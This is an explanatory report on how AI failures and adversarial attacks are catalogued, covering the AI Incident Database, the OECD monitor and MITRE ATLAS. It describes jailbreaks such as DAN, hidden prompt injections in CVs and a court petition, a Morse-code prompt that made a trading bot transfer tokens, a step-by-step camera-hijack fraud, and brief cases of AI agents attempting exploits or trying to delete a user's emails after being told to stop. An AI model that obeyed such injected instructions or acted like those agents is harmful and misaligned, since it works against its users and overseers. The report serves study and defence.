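# Records of AI failures and the history of defences against adversarial attacks

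## What counts as a failure, an attack and a defence

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave wrongly through its inputs, its training data or its outputs. Spammers were attacking mail filters by the early 2000s, researchers began attacking image-recognition networks about a decade later, and people now attack chatbots and AI agents. Developers respond with defences, and attackers look for ways round them. Some of this is recorded in incident databases, vulnerability lists, published case studies and papers in which one research group retests another's defence.

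Together these traces document many failures, but they are poorly organised. To write a history of defences from them, a historian has to work out which attack came first, how developers responded, whether the response kept working, and what replaced it if it didn't. Few records contain all of this information. Most of the people who compiled them had other purposes, and they disagree even about whether a given event was an attack.

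### Kinds of attack

In evasion, an attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard University, calls this a perturbation attack. In one of its examples, researchers added noise to an X-ray image, which changed a model's reading from normal to abnormal.

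Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants data that a model will learn from, so that it learns something the attacker wants. If spammers open thousands of mail accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam", a filter that trains on those reports will begin to let the messages through. Even a small amount of malicious data can have a large effect. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8% to data for predicting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

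Language models brought new forms of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") jailbreak, users told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The security researcher Joseph Thacker told SecurityWeek that a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it among its real-world examples. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so that it acts against the interests of its user or operator. A job applicant might add white text to a CV telling the employer's screening model to rank the application first.

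*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection, according to an OECD summary. The CV trick is indirect. Direct injection comes from the person typing and overlaps with jailbreaking, so catalogues can label the same event differently.

Some attackers try to steal a model or the data it was trained on. In model theft, the attacker copies a model by querying it. Researchers recovered a credit-risk model on the BigML platform this way within ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. In training data extraction, the attacker gets a model to output data it was trained on, such as a stranger's phone number that a chatbot repeats from its training text.

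### Threat models, defences and measurements

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a threat model for a spam filter, the attacker might want a message delivered, be able to rewrite the text but not the link it advertises, and have no access to the filter's code but be able to send test messages to their own account. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide attackers by knowledge into black-box attackers, who can only send queries and look at the responses, and white-box attackers, who know the algorithm or have the model's code.

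A defence is any change developers make to a model, its training, its inputs or the system around it in the hope of stopping attacks. Retraining a filter on misspelled spam and capping the number of queries per account are both defences. Whether either works depends on the threat model. The cap may stop someone with one account from copying a model, but not someone with a thousand accounts.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. A static test set, by contrast, is a fixed list of old attacks that testers replay against a new defence. Suppose a developer teaches a filter fifty known misspellings of "free". The filter will do very well when tested on those fifty, but an adaptive attacker will invent a new one. In re-evaluation studies, researchers test other people's published defences again with stronger attacks. These studies supply much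 of the best evidence on whether a defence lasted.

A common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tested cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting cases. If testers make 100 forbidden requests ten times each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 requests, the rate is 3% per attempt and 20% per request.

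Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For images, researchers commonly set a limit ε on how far the attacker may change a picture. A model *f* is robust on an image *x* with correct label *y* if *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ within distance ε of *x*. Testers can seldom check every *x*′, so they run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more failures.

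### Incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations

An incident is an event in which an AI system in use contributed to harm or near harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers carry out an attack under controlled conditions. For example, one group designed glasses that stopped a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer correctly, which showed a vulnerability but caused no incident. A history that mixes the three can get its dates wrong, because years can pass between the first warning and the first harm.

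The theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain, came almost two years after a researcher warned of the type of flaw involved. According to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), Andrew Miller gave that warning in August 2014, and his colleagues began writing a public call for a moratorium on the fund in May 2016. Three weeks later, an attacker used the flaw to withdraw money repeatedly before the code updated the balance.

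It is much less clear that the theft was an *AI* incident. It is listed as *Incident 50* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, but a human analyst notes there that The DAO may not have involved any AI. The entry describes an attacker stealing 3.7 million ether, then worth $70 million, yet its machine-generated label for intent is "Unintentional". That label is for risks that arise as an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it can describe the software, which was not pursuing a theft, but not the attacker. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that sorts a sample of failures by cause, treats the event as hacking. Researchers call this sorting by a written scheme "coding", and when a scheme has only one field for intent, the coder has to decide whose intent to record.

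Misuse of AI and attacks carried out by AI also need to be separated from attacks on AI. Someone who clones a manager's voice to order a bank transfer is misusing AI, but the cloning software works as its makers intended. When an AI agent breaks into a company's server, the agent is the attacker. Neither case reveals much about how well AI systems withstand attack. A single event can still involve more than one category, as when a fraudster attacks a chatbot by jailbreaking it and then misuses it to write phishing emails. Older samples of incidents often mix these categories. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* includes three cases of people manipulating AI into producing inappropriate content or hate speech, two of hacking and one of a faked video of a public official. It puts the malicious share of incidents below 10%, but that figure depends heavily on which of these cases count as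 malicious.

### A timeline without attacks

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled an early list of AI failures and tried to avoid the problem by leaving attacks out. (Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) Their timeline, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, has sixteen one-line entries. It begins in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems, and includes a false nuclear alarm in 1983, a stock-market crash in 2010 and image-tagging software that labelled black people as gorillas in 2015. The last of the six entries for 2016 is a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter.

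The list includes only failures of the intelligence a system was supposed to display, and only the first occurrence of each. It leaves out failures "due to hacking or other intentional causes". This is reasonable because a stolen password is not evidence of what a model has learned. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also argue that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people is not functional. They predict that malevolent incidents will become more frequent and more severe, but the list cannot support this prediction because it leaves out attacks.

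The exclusion was not applied consistently either. The last entry is about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had deliberately provoked. An entry for 2013, on networks that detected "phantom objects" in noise images, cites the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples, inputs that researchers alter on purpose so that a network misclassifies them. The entry is therefore a laboratory demonstration of evasion. The 2010 crash is a doubtful inclusion as well, because Yampolskiy later helped to code it as partly malicious. The 2015 entry, on a content filter that let inappropriate material through, is only one line long, which is too little to tell whether the filter missed the material or somebody had disguised it.

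The later coding of the crash comes from Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*. They adopt a definition from safety engineering, in which a failure is an event where a system does not perform its expected function for a specified time and under specified conditions. An error is a standing condition that may lead to a failure. Under this definition, a successful attack is arguably not a failure if the designers never specified that the system must work with an attacker present. A threat model resolves this by including the attacker in the specified conditions.

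Scott and Yampolskiy code each failure for its consequences, its preventability, the stage of development at which it entered, and its "agency", meaning the degree of human intention behind it. Agency has four levels. An accidental failure is one nobody could reasonably have foreseen, a negligent one could have been foreseen, an intentional one is deliberate but without malice, and a malicious one is meant to do harm. They code Tay as accidental, and as preventable with some difficulty, yet they code as malicious a pizza company's loyalty app that awarded points for fake pictures of pizza. They warn that judgements of agency are partly subjective, and "accidental" is a defensible description of what Microsoft wanted, but it fits poorly with what the users were doing. They coded the 2010 crash as both accidental and malicious, and the same two codes would have suited Tay.

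### What the first-occurrence rule removes

For a student of defences, the rule of listing only first occurrences is a bigger limitation than the exclusion of attacks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledge that the same problems often recur in later years, and those recurrences are the evidence on whether a fix worked. The timeline gives the 2010 crash one line, but Scott and Yampolskiy mention that remedial efforts did not prevent further flash crashes in 2015. Under the rule, a problem that engineers solved for good gets the same single dated line as one that persisted despite every remedy.

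The rule also affects the "exponential trend" claimed in the 2016 paper, where ten of the sixteen entries fall in 2015 and 2016. A count of first occurrences measures new *kinds* of failure, so it depends on how finely the compiler divides the kinds and how hard anyone has looked. Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for examples, and collecting them this way is likely to favour recent news. When he republished the list in Mind Matters as *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), it had grown to twenty entries under the same rules and still included Tay. The earliest of the four additions dated from 1977, and none was later than 2016. His fuller successor paper, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), is presented as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. Scott and Yampolskiy describe it as listing several dozen, and it repeats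 the forecast that failures will become more frequent and more serious.

### Sorting by intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues include attacks in their catalogue of failures and sort the entries by cause. They list eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a formally correct but unsafe result. They class Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning, reasoning that Microsoft trained the bot on some of its past conversations, so hostile users with only a Twitter account could spoil future ones. The label depends on that technical claim. If the users had only coaxed out bad replies without changing the model, their act would have been just as deliberate, but it would not have been poisoning.

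The split between intentional and unintentional failures can separate errors that look identical from outside. A classifier may misread a photograph because of fog, which is an unintentional failure in this scheme, or because an attacker added noise, which is an intentional one. The distinction matters for the history of defences because attackers, unlike fog, adapt to fixes, so a fix that handles bad weather for years may fail within a week against people who study it.

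The catalogue is limited as a historical source because it describes types of failure, mostly with examples from research papers, and does not follow any of them through time. Siva Kumar and colleagues also decline to prescribe technical defences because, they argue, these depend on the scenario and the threat model. The catalogue's practical effect was that Microsoft began to require a threat model from its engineers before they deployed a machine-learning system.

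The catalogue helps to explain why records of attacks are so patchy. In seven of the eleven intentional failures, including evasion and poisoning, the attacker does not break any traditional rule of access or authorisation, but sends queries or data as any customer would. A security log designed to detect break-ins will show nothing unusual, and the public is likely to hear of such an attack only if it does visible harm or somebody publishes it.

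## The AI Incident Database and what it records about attacks

The AI Incident Database collects news of harm from AI, which may include attacks that do visible harm. It is therefore an obvious place to look for attacks on systems in everyday use. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the site, which opened in November 2020. Attacks on AI are a small minority of its entries, but the published figures for their share differ.

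McGregor (2021), who founded the database, argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures. A few individuals kept lists on Google Docs and GitHub, but engineers had to page through links to find a case that resembled their own. McGregor took aviation and computer security as models. Aviation investigators archive each accident with their findings on its technical and human causes. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed software weakness a number that everyone can use to refer to it. The AI Incident Database also numbers its incidents, but it has no investigators, and its editors work from what other people have published.

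### From news story to numbered entry

Anyone can submit a link to a public document, usually a news story, through a form on the site. Software compares it with the reports in the archive, and an editor then decides whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system and, if so, whether the event is new. A new event gets its own incident number, and further reports of a known event go under the existing number. McGregor's example is incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which had 18 reports when he wrote.

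He kept more than one report per event because people often disagree about what happened. In the Boeing case, they disagreed about how far the technology was to blame. Extra reports also give searches more words to match, and the number of reports roughly indicates public interest. It is a poor guide to severity, because a sensational event can attract as many reports as a damaging one.

Editors of the AI Incident Database follow a growing set of written rules, but according to its guide, they do not judge the truth of every factual claim. This is why the titles often include "reportedly" and "allegedly".

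### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

A report is a source document. An incident is an event in which an AI system was allegedly involved in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Near harm includes incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed two further units in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The AI Incident Database does not count an unexploited vulnerability as an incident, so editors should file an issue if researchers show that a chatbot could leak its users' data. If a thief then exploits the weakness, the theft is an incident.

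A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced the category to save work, since every new incident takes an editor's time and gives others more to investigate and classify.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly survey by one of the database's editors, lists a case from May 2026 as incident 1556. A user of X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code to a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok and got it to transfer tokens worth $200,000. If someone else used the same trick to steal from the same bot a week later, the cause, harm and system would all match, so an editor could file the second theft as a variant of incident 1556. If the trick worked on another company's bot, the system would be different and the editor would open a new incident.

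If the developer blocked Morse code and the next thief switched to another cipher, it would be harder to decide whether the second theft was a variant or a new incident. One editor might see the same cause, a bot that obeys encoded instructions, while another might see a new one. This imagined theft would be more useful to the history of defences than the original, because it would show a defence failing, but the editors would probably give it much less attention if they recorded it as a variant.

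### What the editors found hard to decide

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and groups the difficult decisions under four themes.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Disinformation campaigns raise the same problem because they keep changing and spreading. A jailbreak that users pass around for months while the developer keeps patching the model would raise it too. An editor would have to give the jailbreak one date, even though a historian of defences would most want to know what changed during those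 months.

A second difficulty is that a popular system can fail many people in the same way. If a chatbot has millions of users, even a rare error may affect thousands of them. News reports sometimes group such cases without enough detail to separate them, as with an official investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla accidents. One incident number can therefore cover a single event or many.

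Harm to society as a whole is also hard to record. In incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result, and it is uncertain whether any individual viewer was harmed. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others.

The last theme is missing information, which matters most for attacks. Editors seldom know which model a company used or how the company configured it. The company may not know either, if its logs are incomplete or someone deliberately destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues add that a claim about cause is a claim about what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. They conclude that some facts would remain unknown even if the law required companies to report incidents. For instance, a news story about the abusive language of Microsoft's chatbot Tay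 cannot establish whether its users had poisoned it.

### Three classification schemes

The core fields of an entry include its title, date and description, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. No core field records the method of an attack or the remedy. Classifications are separate from these fields, and McGregor designed the site so that outside groups could each maintain their own classification scheme without having to agree with one another.

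The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a scheme for classifying harm. Its annotators decide whether tangible harm (loss, damage or injury) occurred, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the technology had a clear and direct link to the outcome. They can answer "maybe" when, for example, they cannot tell AI from ordinary automation. They also record intangible harm, which depends more on social norms and is harder to establish. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to help annotators agree, but Paeth and colleagues report that some disagreement remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

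The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies incidents by their technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, which AI technique it used and why it failed, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The annotator also copies the relevant passage from the report and explains the choice, so that others can revise it later. This is more useful for studying attacks than a record of harm, and the "potential" label suits news stories that give little detail. However, the scheme fits poorly when someone uses a working system to do harm, as with a deepfake, because there is no technical failure to classify. Long-running incidents are also difficult, since developers may change the model or add protections while they continue.

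Both schemes depend on human annotators, who by 2024 had classified 214 incidents with the CSET scheme and 188 with GMF, each less than a third of the database. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that people still filled in these optional fields inconsistently and that most entries had only the core fields filled in, so a search for attacks by classification will miss many of them.

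The third scheme comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A language model applies it, so its coverage is much wider. One set of labels records whether a human or an AI caused the incident, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Another set places each incident in one of seven risk domains and a narrower subdomain. Attacks on AI belong in subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

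### How many entries are attacks on AI

In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, who took the figures from MIT's tracker. By mid-November the newest entry on its home page was number 1828, though the highest number is not an exact count of incidents. In that entry, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during a safety test, so the AI was the attacker.

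The growth results partly from how the editors work. Atherton lists 108 new incidents for the three months to January 2026, and his roundup for May to July lists 148. The later roundup includes a large group from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched for earlier cases. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

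*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* draws its malicious cases from the database when it held only 92 incidents, eight of which involved some malicious intent. Four of the eight were attacks on AI: the three cases of manipulated content or hate speech, and a hack that spoofed a biometric check. The theft from The DAO is a fifth if the fund's code counts as AI. The others were the faked video, a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots that fought over edits. Attacks on AI therefore made up about 5% of the entries, while incidents involving malicious intent made up about 9%.

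Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives attacks a category of their own. Working at CSET, she studied more than 200 incidents and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm:

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm |
| Misuse | A user does harm with it against the developer's intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker changes what the system does |
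| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or correct its mistakes |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting |

She counts the first three as intentional and the others as unintentional. The original incidents were not a random selection, so she tested the categories on 200 randomly selected incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, and in 48 she could not tell misuse from harm by design because too little information about the system was public. An incident can count under more than one mechanism.

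Hoffmann finds that most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. Researchers showed, for example, that they could alter the answers of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, make a Tesla veer towards oncoming traffic, and get ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers and addresses from its training data. Anyone counting attacks has to decide whether to include these demonstrations. Outside the laboratory, attackers mostly wanted to get round the safeguards of generative models. Users were jailbreaking ChatGPT shortly after its release, and Hoffmann reports that jailbreak prompts still work on extensively safety-tested models.

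Her category leaves out some deliberate manipulation. She classes as misuse a campaign in which antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", which put them at the top of Google's image results for that phrase. She also classes as misuse the mass reporting of minority creators' TikTok posts to make the moderation system remove them. Both are adversarial attacks, because people fed a system inputs designed to make it behave wrongly. A count based on her categories would miss them, along with attacks before deployment, which she sets aside.

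### Why "intentional" does not mean "attack"

The MIT labels do not give a reliable count of attacks on AI systems. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's page for the MIT scheme showed 988 classified incidents, of which 560 were unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 neither. "Intentional" means only that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, so the label applies to a swindler who clones a voice as well as to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot. It can also miss a real attack, as it did with the theft from The DAO. The domain for malicious actors had 283 incidents, of which 193 were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 were disinformation, surveillance and influence. Both of these subdomains are for people who use AI against other people.

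The number of incidents in subdomain 2.2 would be more useful. It was not among the five largest subdomains, but the whole domain of privacy and security had 76 of the 988 incidents, so subdomain 2.2 had at most 7.7%. The real figure is probably lower, because the domain also covers systems that leak or infer personal information. Some entries in 2.2 may also be vulnerabilities that nobody had exploited. However, the count may miss some attacks, because each incident gets only one subdomain and the classifier may put an attack that led to hate speech under toxic content.

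The same problem affects trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents that are intentional has grown every year since 2021, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Deepfakes and fraud probably explain much more of the rise than attacks on AI do.

It is also uncertain how well the language model recognises an attack. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with those answers. For subdomains, the models that fell short of the agreement between the two reviewers did so by about one incident in ten, too small a gap to mean much in this sample. The reviewers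 agreed only moderately on some questions. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only one incident in the sample concerned privacy and security, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about how well the models apply the label for attacks.

*RiskNet* (2026) is a data set that uses the same MIT categories but draws on a different collection of news. In it, 9.09% of incidents are in the subdomain for vulnerabilities and attacks, and another 18.16% are in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In the AI Incident Database, that second subdomain could have had at most 6 of the 988 incidents. Such a large gap suggests that these shares depend heavily on the choice of news stories and the classifier.

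Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148 incidents, 11 of them in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least two of the 11 are clearly attacks on AI: the Morse-code theft, and a petition to a Brazilian labour court with a hidden prompt meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. A third probably is, since Meta's support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. Much of the rest of the group is misuse or malfunction, such as phishing sites that criminals built with Gemini and an agent that tried to delete its user's emails after being told to stop. Scams and impersonation, by comparison, have 27 entries.

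A few per cent therefore seems a reasonable estimate, with 10% as a generous upper limit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* put the number of classified incidents at 1,600 in November 2026, which would mean dozens of attacks on AI, perhaps a hundred or more. A better figure would require reading the entries and applying a single definition of an attack.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

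The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases automatically from the news service Event Registry. In November 2026 it listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD defines a "hazard" as harm that has not yet happened, and the editors of the AI Incident Database plan to align their "issues" category with this definition.

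Automation picks up many more events but does little to separate attacks on AI from the rest. One OECD entry describes attackers who used AI to write malicious code for gaining control of industrial systems. Its AI-generated explanation correctly classes this as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because the use of AI led to harm, but the attackers did not target an AI system. Another entry describes a face-search company that left more than nine million facial images in an unsecured database, an ordinary security lapse at an AI business. A researcher would have to remove such cases by hand. The totals also depend on how much the press writes about AI, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

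The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) grew out of a list started by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. It was one of the lists that McGregor wanted to improve on, complaining that they reflected individual viewpoints and were not comprehensive. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A jailbreak that embarrassed a company could qualify without proof of injury, but an attack that the company kept quiet could not.

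### What the entries show about defences

An entry can establish that an attack worked outside a laboratory, roughly when it happened, which system it affected and who was harmed. Later entries may show that the same kind of attack worked again. A lack of later entries is weak evidence of a successful defence, because attackers or journalists may have lost interest. Daniel Atherton told TIME that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction" of the harm people experience from AI. Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to the most serious ones, and many successful jailbreaks would fall below that threshold.

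The technical fix is usually missing. The site does have a category, "incident response", for documents in which the organisation involved explains what it did. One example is Facebook's statement about The BL, a network that had used its services to manipulate people. Facebook reported removing 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. The editors accept this as a response because it describes the event and the clean-up, but they note that Facebook gave no details on how it would prevent a recurrence. The BL was a case of misuse, but a statement about an attack on AI could have the same gap. A news story can accurately report the sum stolen in the Morse-code theft and still leave out what a historian would need to know: what checks the trading bot had, why they missed the message, what the developer changed afterwards and whether anyone got past the change.

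Hoffmann points out that a weakness in an AI model may have no effective patch, or only one that costs too much or creates new problems, and that a measure against one attack often fails against similar ones. If an entry does not mention a fix, the developer may have made one privately or may never have found one, and readers cannot tell which from the entry alone.

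## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks linked to countermeasures

Attacks on AI make up only a small part of the databases of harm. In @IT's *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」* (2026), a Japanese security writer sorted the roughly 9,900 records that the OECD's monitor gathered between August 2024 and August 2026, and found that about 240, or about 2%, concerned attacks on AI. MITRE ATLAS instead catalogues attacks, including ones that harmed nobody, and links the attackers' methods to measures that might stop them.

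MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of the ways intruders break into ordinary computer networks (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, 2026).

### Tactics, techniques and steps

In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of reaching it. A case study breaks one attack into steps, each with a tactic, a technique, a short description of what the attacker did and a pointer to the next step. A mitigation is a countermeasure, which MITRE links to the techniques it might work against.

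The catalogue's data file for July 2026, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics. Fourteen, such as Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and Exfiltration (stealing data), have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from sending it queries to standing in front of its camera. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the target to practise on.

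Breaking an attack into steps can show where a defender might have interrupted it. In one case study, Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal cloud service. The team logged in with a valid account, copied the model and its training data by conventional means, designed inputs offline that the model would misjudge, and sent them to the live service. Only the later steps were specific to machine learning. Tighter control over who could copy the model file might have made the attack much harder, even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

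### The camera hijack

One of the few crimes among the early case studies is an attack on the face-recognition service of a government tax office in Shanghai. According to MITRE, two people began the scheme in 2018, set up a shell company, sent invoices to supposed clients through the tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a page on a third-party site that displays ATLAS data, lists eight steps:

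| Step | Tactic | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Collected identity details and high-definition face photos from an online black market |
| 2 | Resource Development | Registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' names |
| 3 | Resource Development | Bought customised low-end mobile phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | Obtained altered versions of Android and a virtual camera app |
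| 5 | Resource Development | Obtained software that turns a photo into a video, with effects such as blinking |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Used the virtual camera to feed the video to the face-recognition service |
| 7 | Initial Access | Passed the identity check as the victim |
| 8 | Impact | Sent the invoices |

Half of the steps are preparation, and the model makes its mistake only at step 7, labelled Evade AI Model. The same label appears in a case study in which MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team trained a proxy model on public data, used it to compute a visual pattern that would cause a misidentification, then printed the pattern and placed it in the system's view. The fraudsters in Shanghai computed no such pattern and instead used a virtual camera to show the system the right face.

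ATLAS links mitigations to techniques rather than to cases, so someone who looks up the countermeasures for Evade AI Model still has to work out which of them fit a particular attack. For example, training a face-recognition model to ignore printed patterns might have stopped MITRE's team, but it would have done nothing against the virtual camera.

Some steps have no obvious countermeasure. The technique at step 3 is Consumer Hardware, and PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* lists no mitigation for it. A tax office cannot stop people from buying phones. The office would have had a better chance of stopping the attack at step 6, for example by having its software check that the video came from the phone's real camera. MITRE does not report whether the office made such a change or whether anyone got past it.

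*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a later exercise by the red team of iProov, a biometrics company. ("KYC" means "know your customer", the identity checks that banks and other firms must make.) The team used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to get past liveness checks, which try to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. According to PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, which appears to describe the same exercise, the researchers also replaced the phone's default camera feed with their own video. The trick that worked in Shanghai thus still worked years later in a test against mobile identity checks. This suggests that the weakness remained common, though it doesn't show that a particular fix failed, because the two targets were different.

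### What the steps add to the case of Tay

The step format also requires the compilers to take a position on how an attack worked. For example, other catalogues disagree about whether the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay was accidental and whether its users poisoned it. MITRE classes the case as an incident, names users of the message board 4chan as the actors and divides the attack into four steps. The users reached Tay through Twitter messages, exploited the fact that it learned from its conversations, filled those conversations with abuse, and so got it to produce abuse unprompted when it talked to other people.

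The last step matters most to the claim of poisoning, since a bot that insults strangers without prompting has presumably learned to do so. But the description of the third step weakens the claim somewhat by attributing the skewed data to Tay's "repeat after me" function, which made the bot repeat whatever a user typed. Some of Tay's offensive tweets could have come from this function alone, without any training. ATLAS puts learning and repetition in one chain and does not separate the tweets that each produced.

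### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft released in 2020 with Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, the University of Toronto and others, according to a glossary by Law, of the University of South Australia. Seven of the current case studies have creation dates of 23 October 2020. An early list, MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, contains eleven case studies, including the camera hijack. The project took its current name in 2021, and MITRE opened the ATLAS website that June with 13 case studies, according to its release note *June 2021* (2021).

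The totals in MITRE's release notes show slow growth at first:

| Release | Case studies | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 | 30 | 17 | None listed |
| October 2021 | 15 | 30 | 17 | None listed |
| September 2025 | 33 | 66 | 46 | 26 |

The figures for the later two releases come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and MITRE's *Updates* (2025). There were still 13 case studies in July 2021. The heading of that month's note, MITRE's *July 2022* (2022), seems to give the wrong year, since the note's version number falls between those of June and October 2021.

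The catalogue then grew much faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project that began in 2024 with more than 20 new case studies, more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 10 mitigations. Its members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Verizon. The training company EC-Council, citing MITRE, puts the current totals at 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. These totals fit the trend but are second-hand, and secondary sites can differ widely. For example, EC-Council gives 170 techniques, whereas AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which reproduces MITRE's data file for May 2026, lists 101. The larger figure probably includes sub-techniques.

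The new entries follow changes in the systems people use. Most of the early case studies concern classifiers, such as malware detectors, a mail filter and face recognition. In November 2023, MITRE announced additions on generative AI. One was PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered a language model to return false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public model hub. Another showed that a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation.

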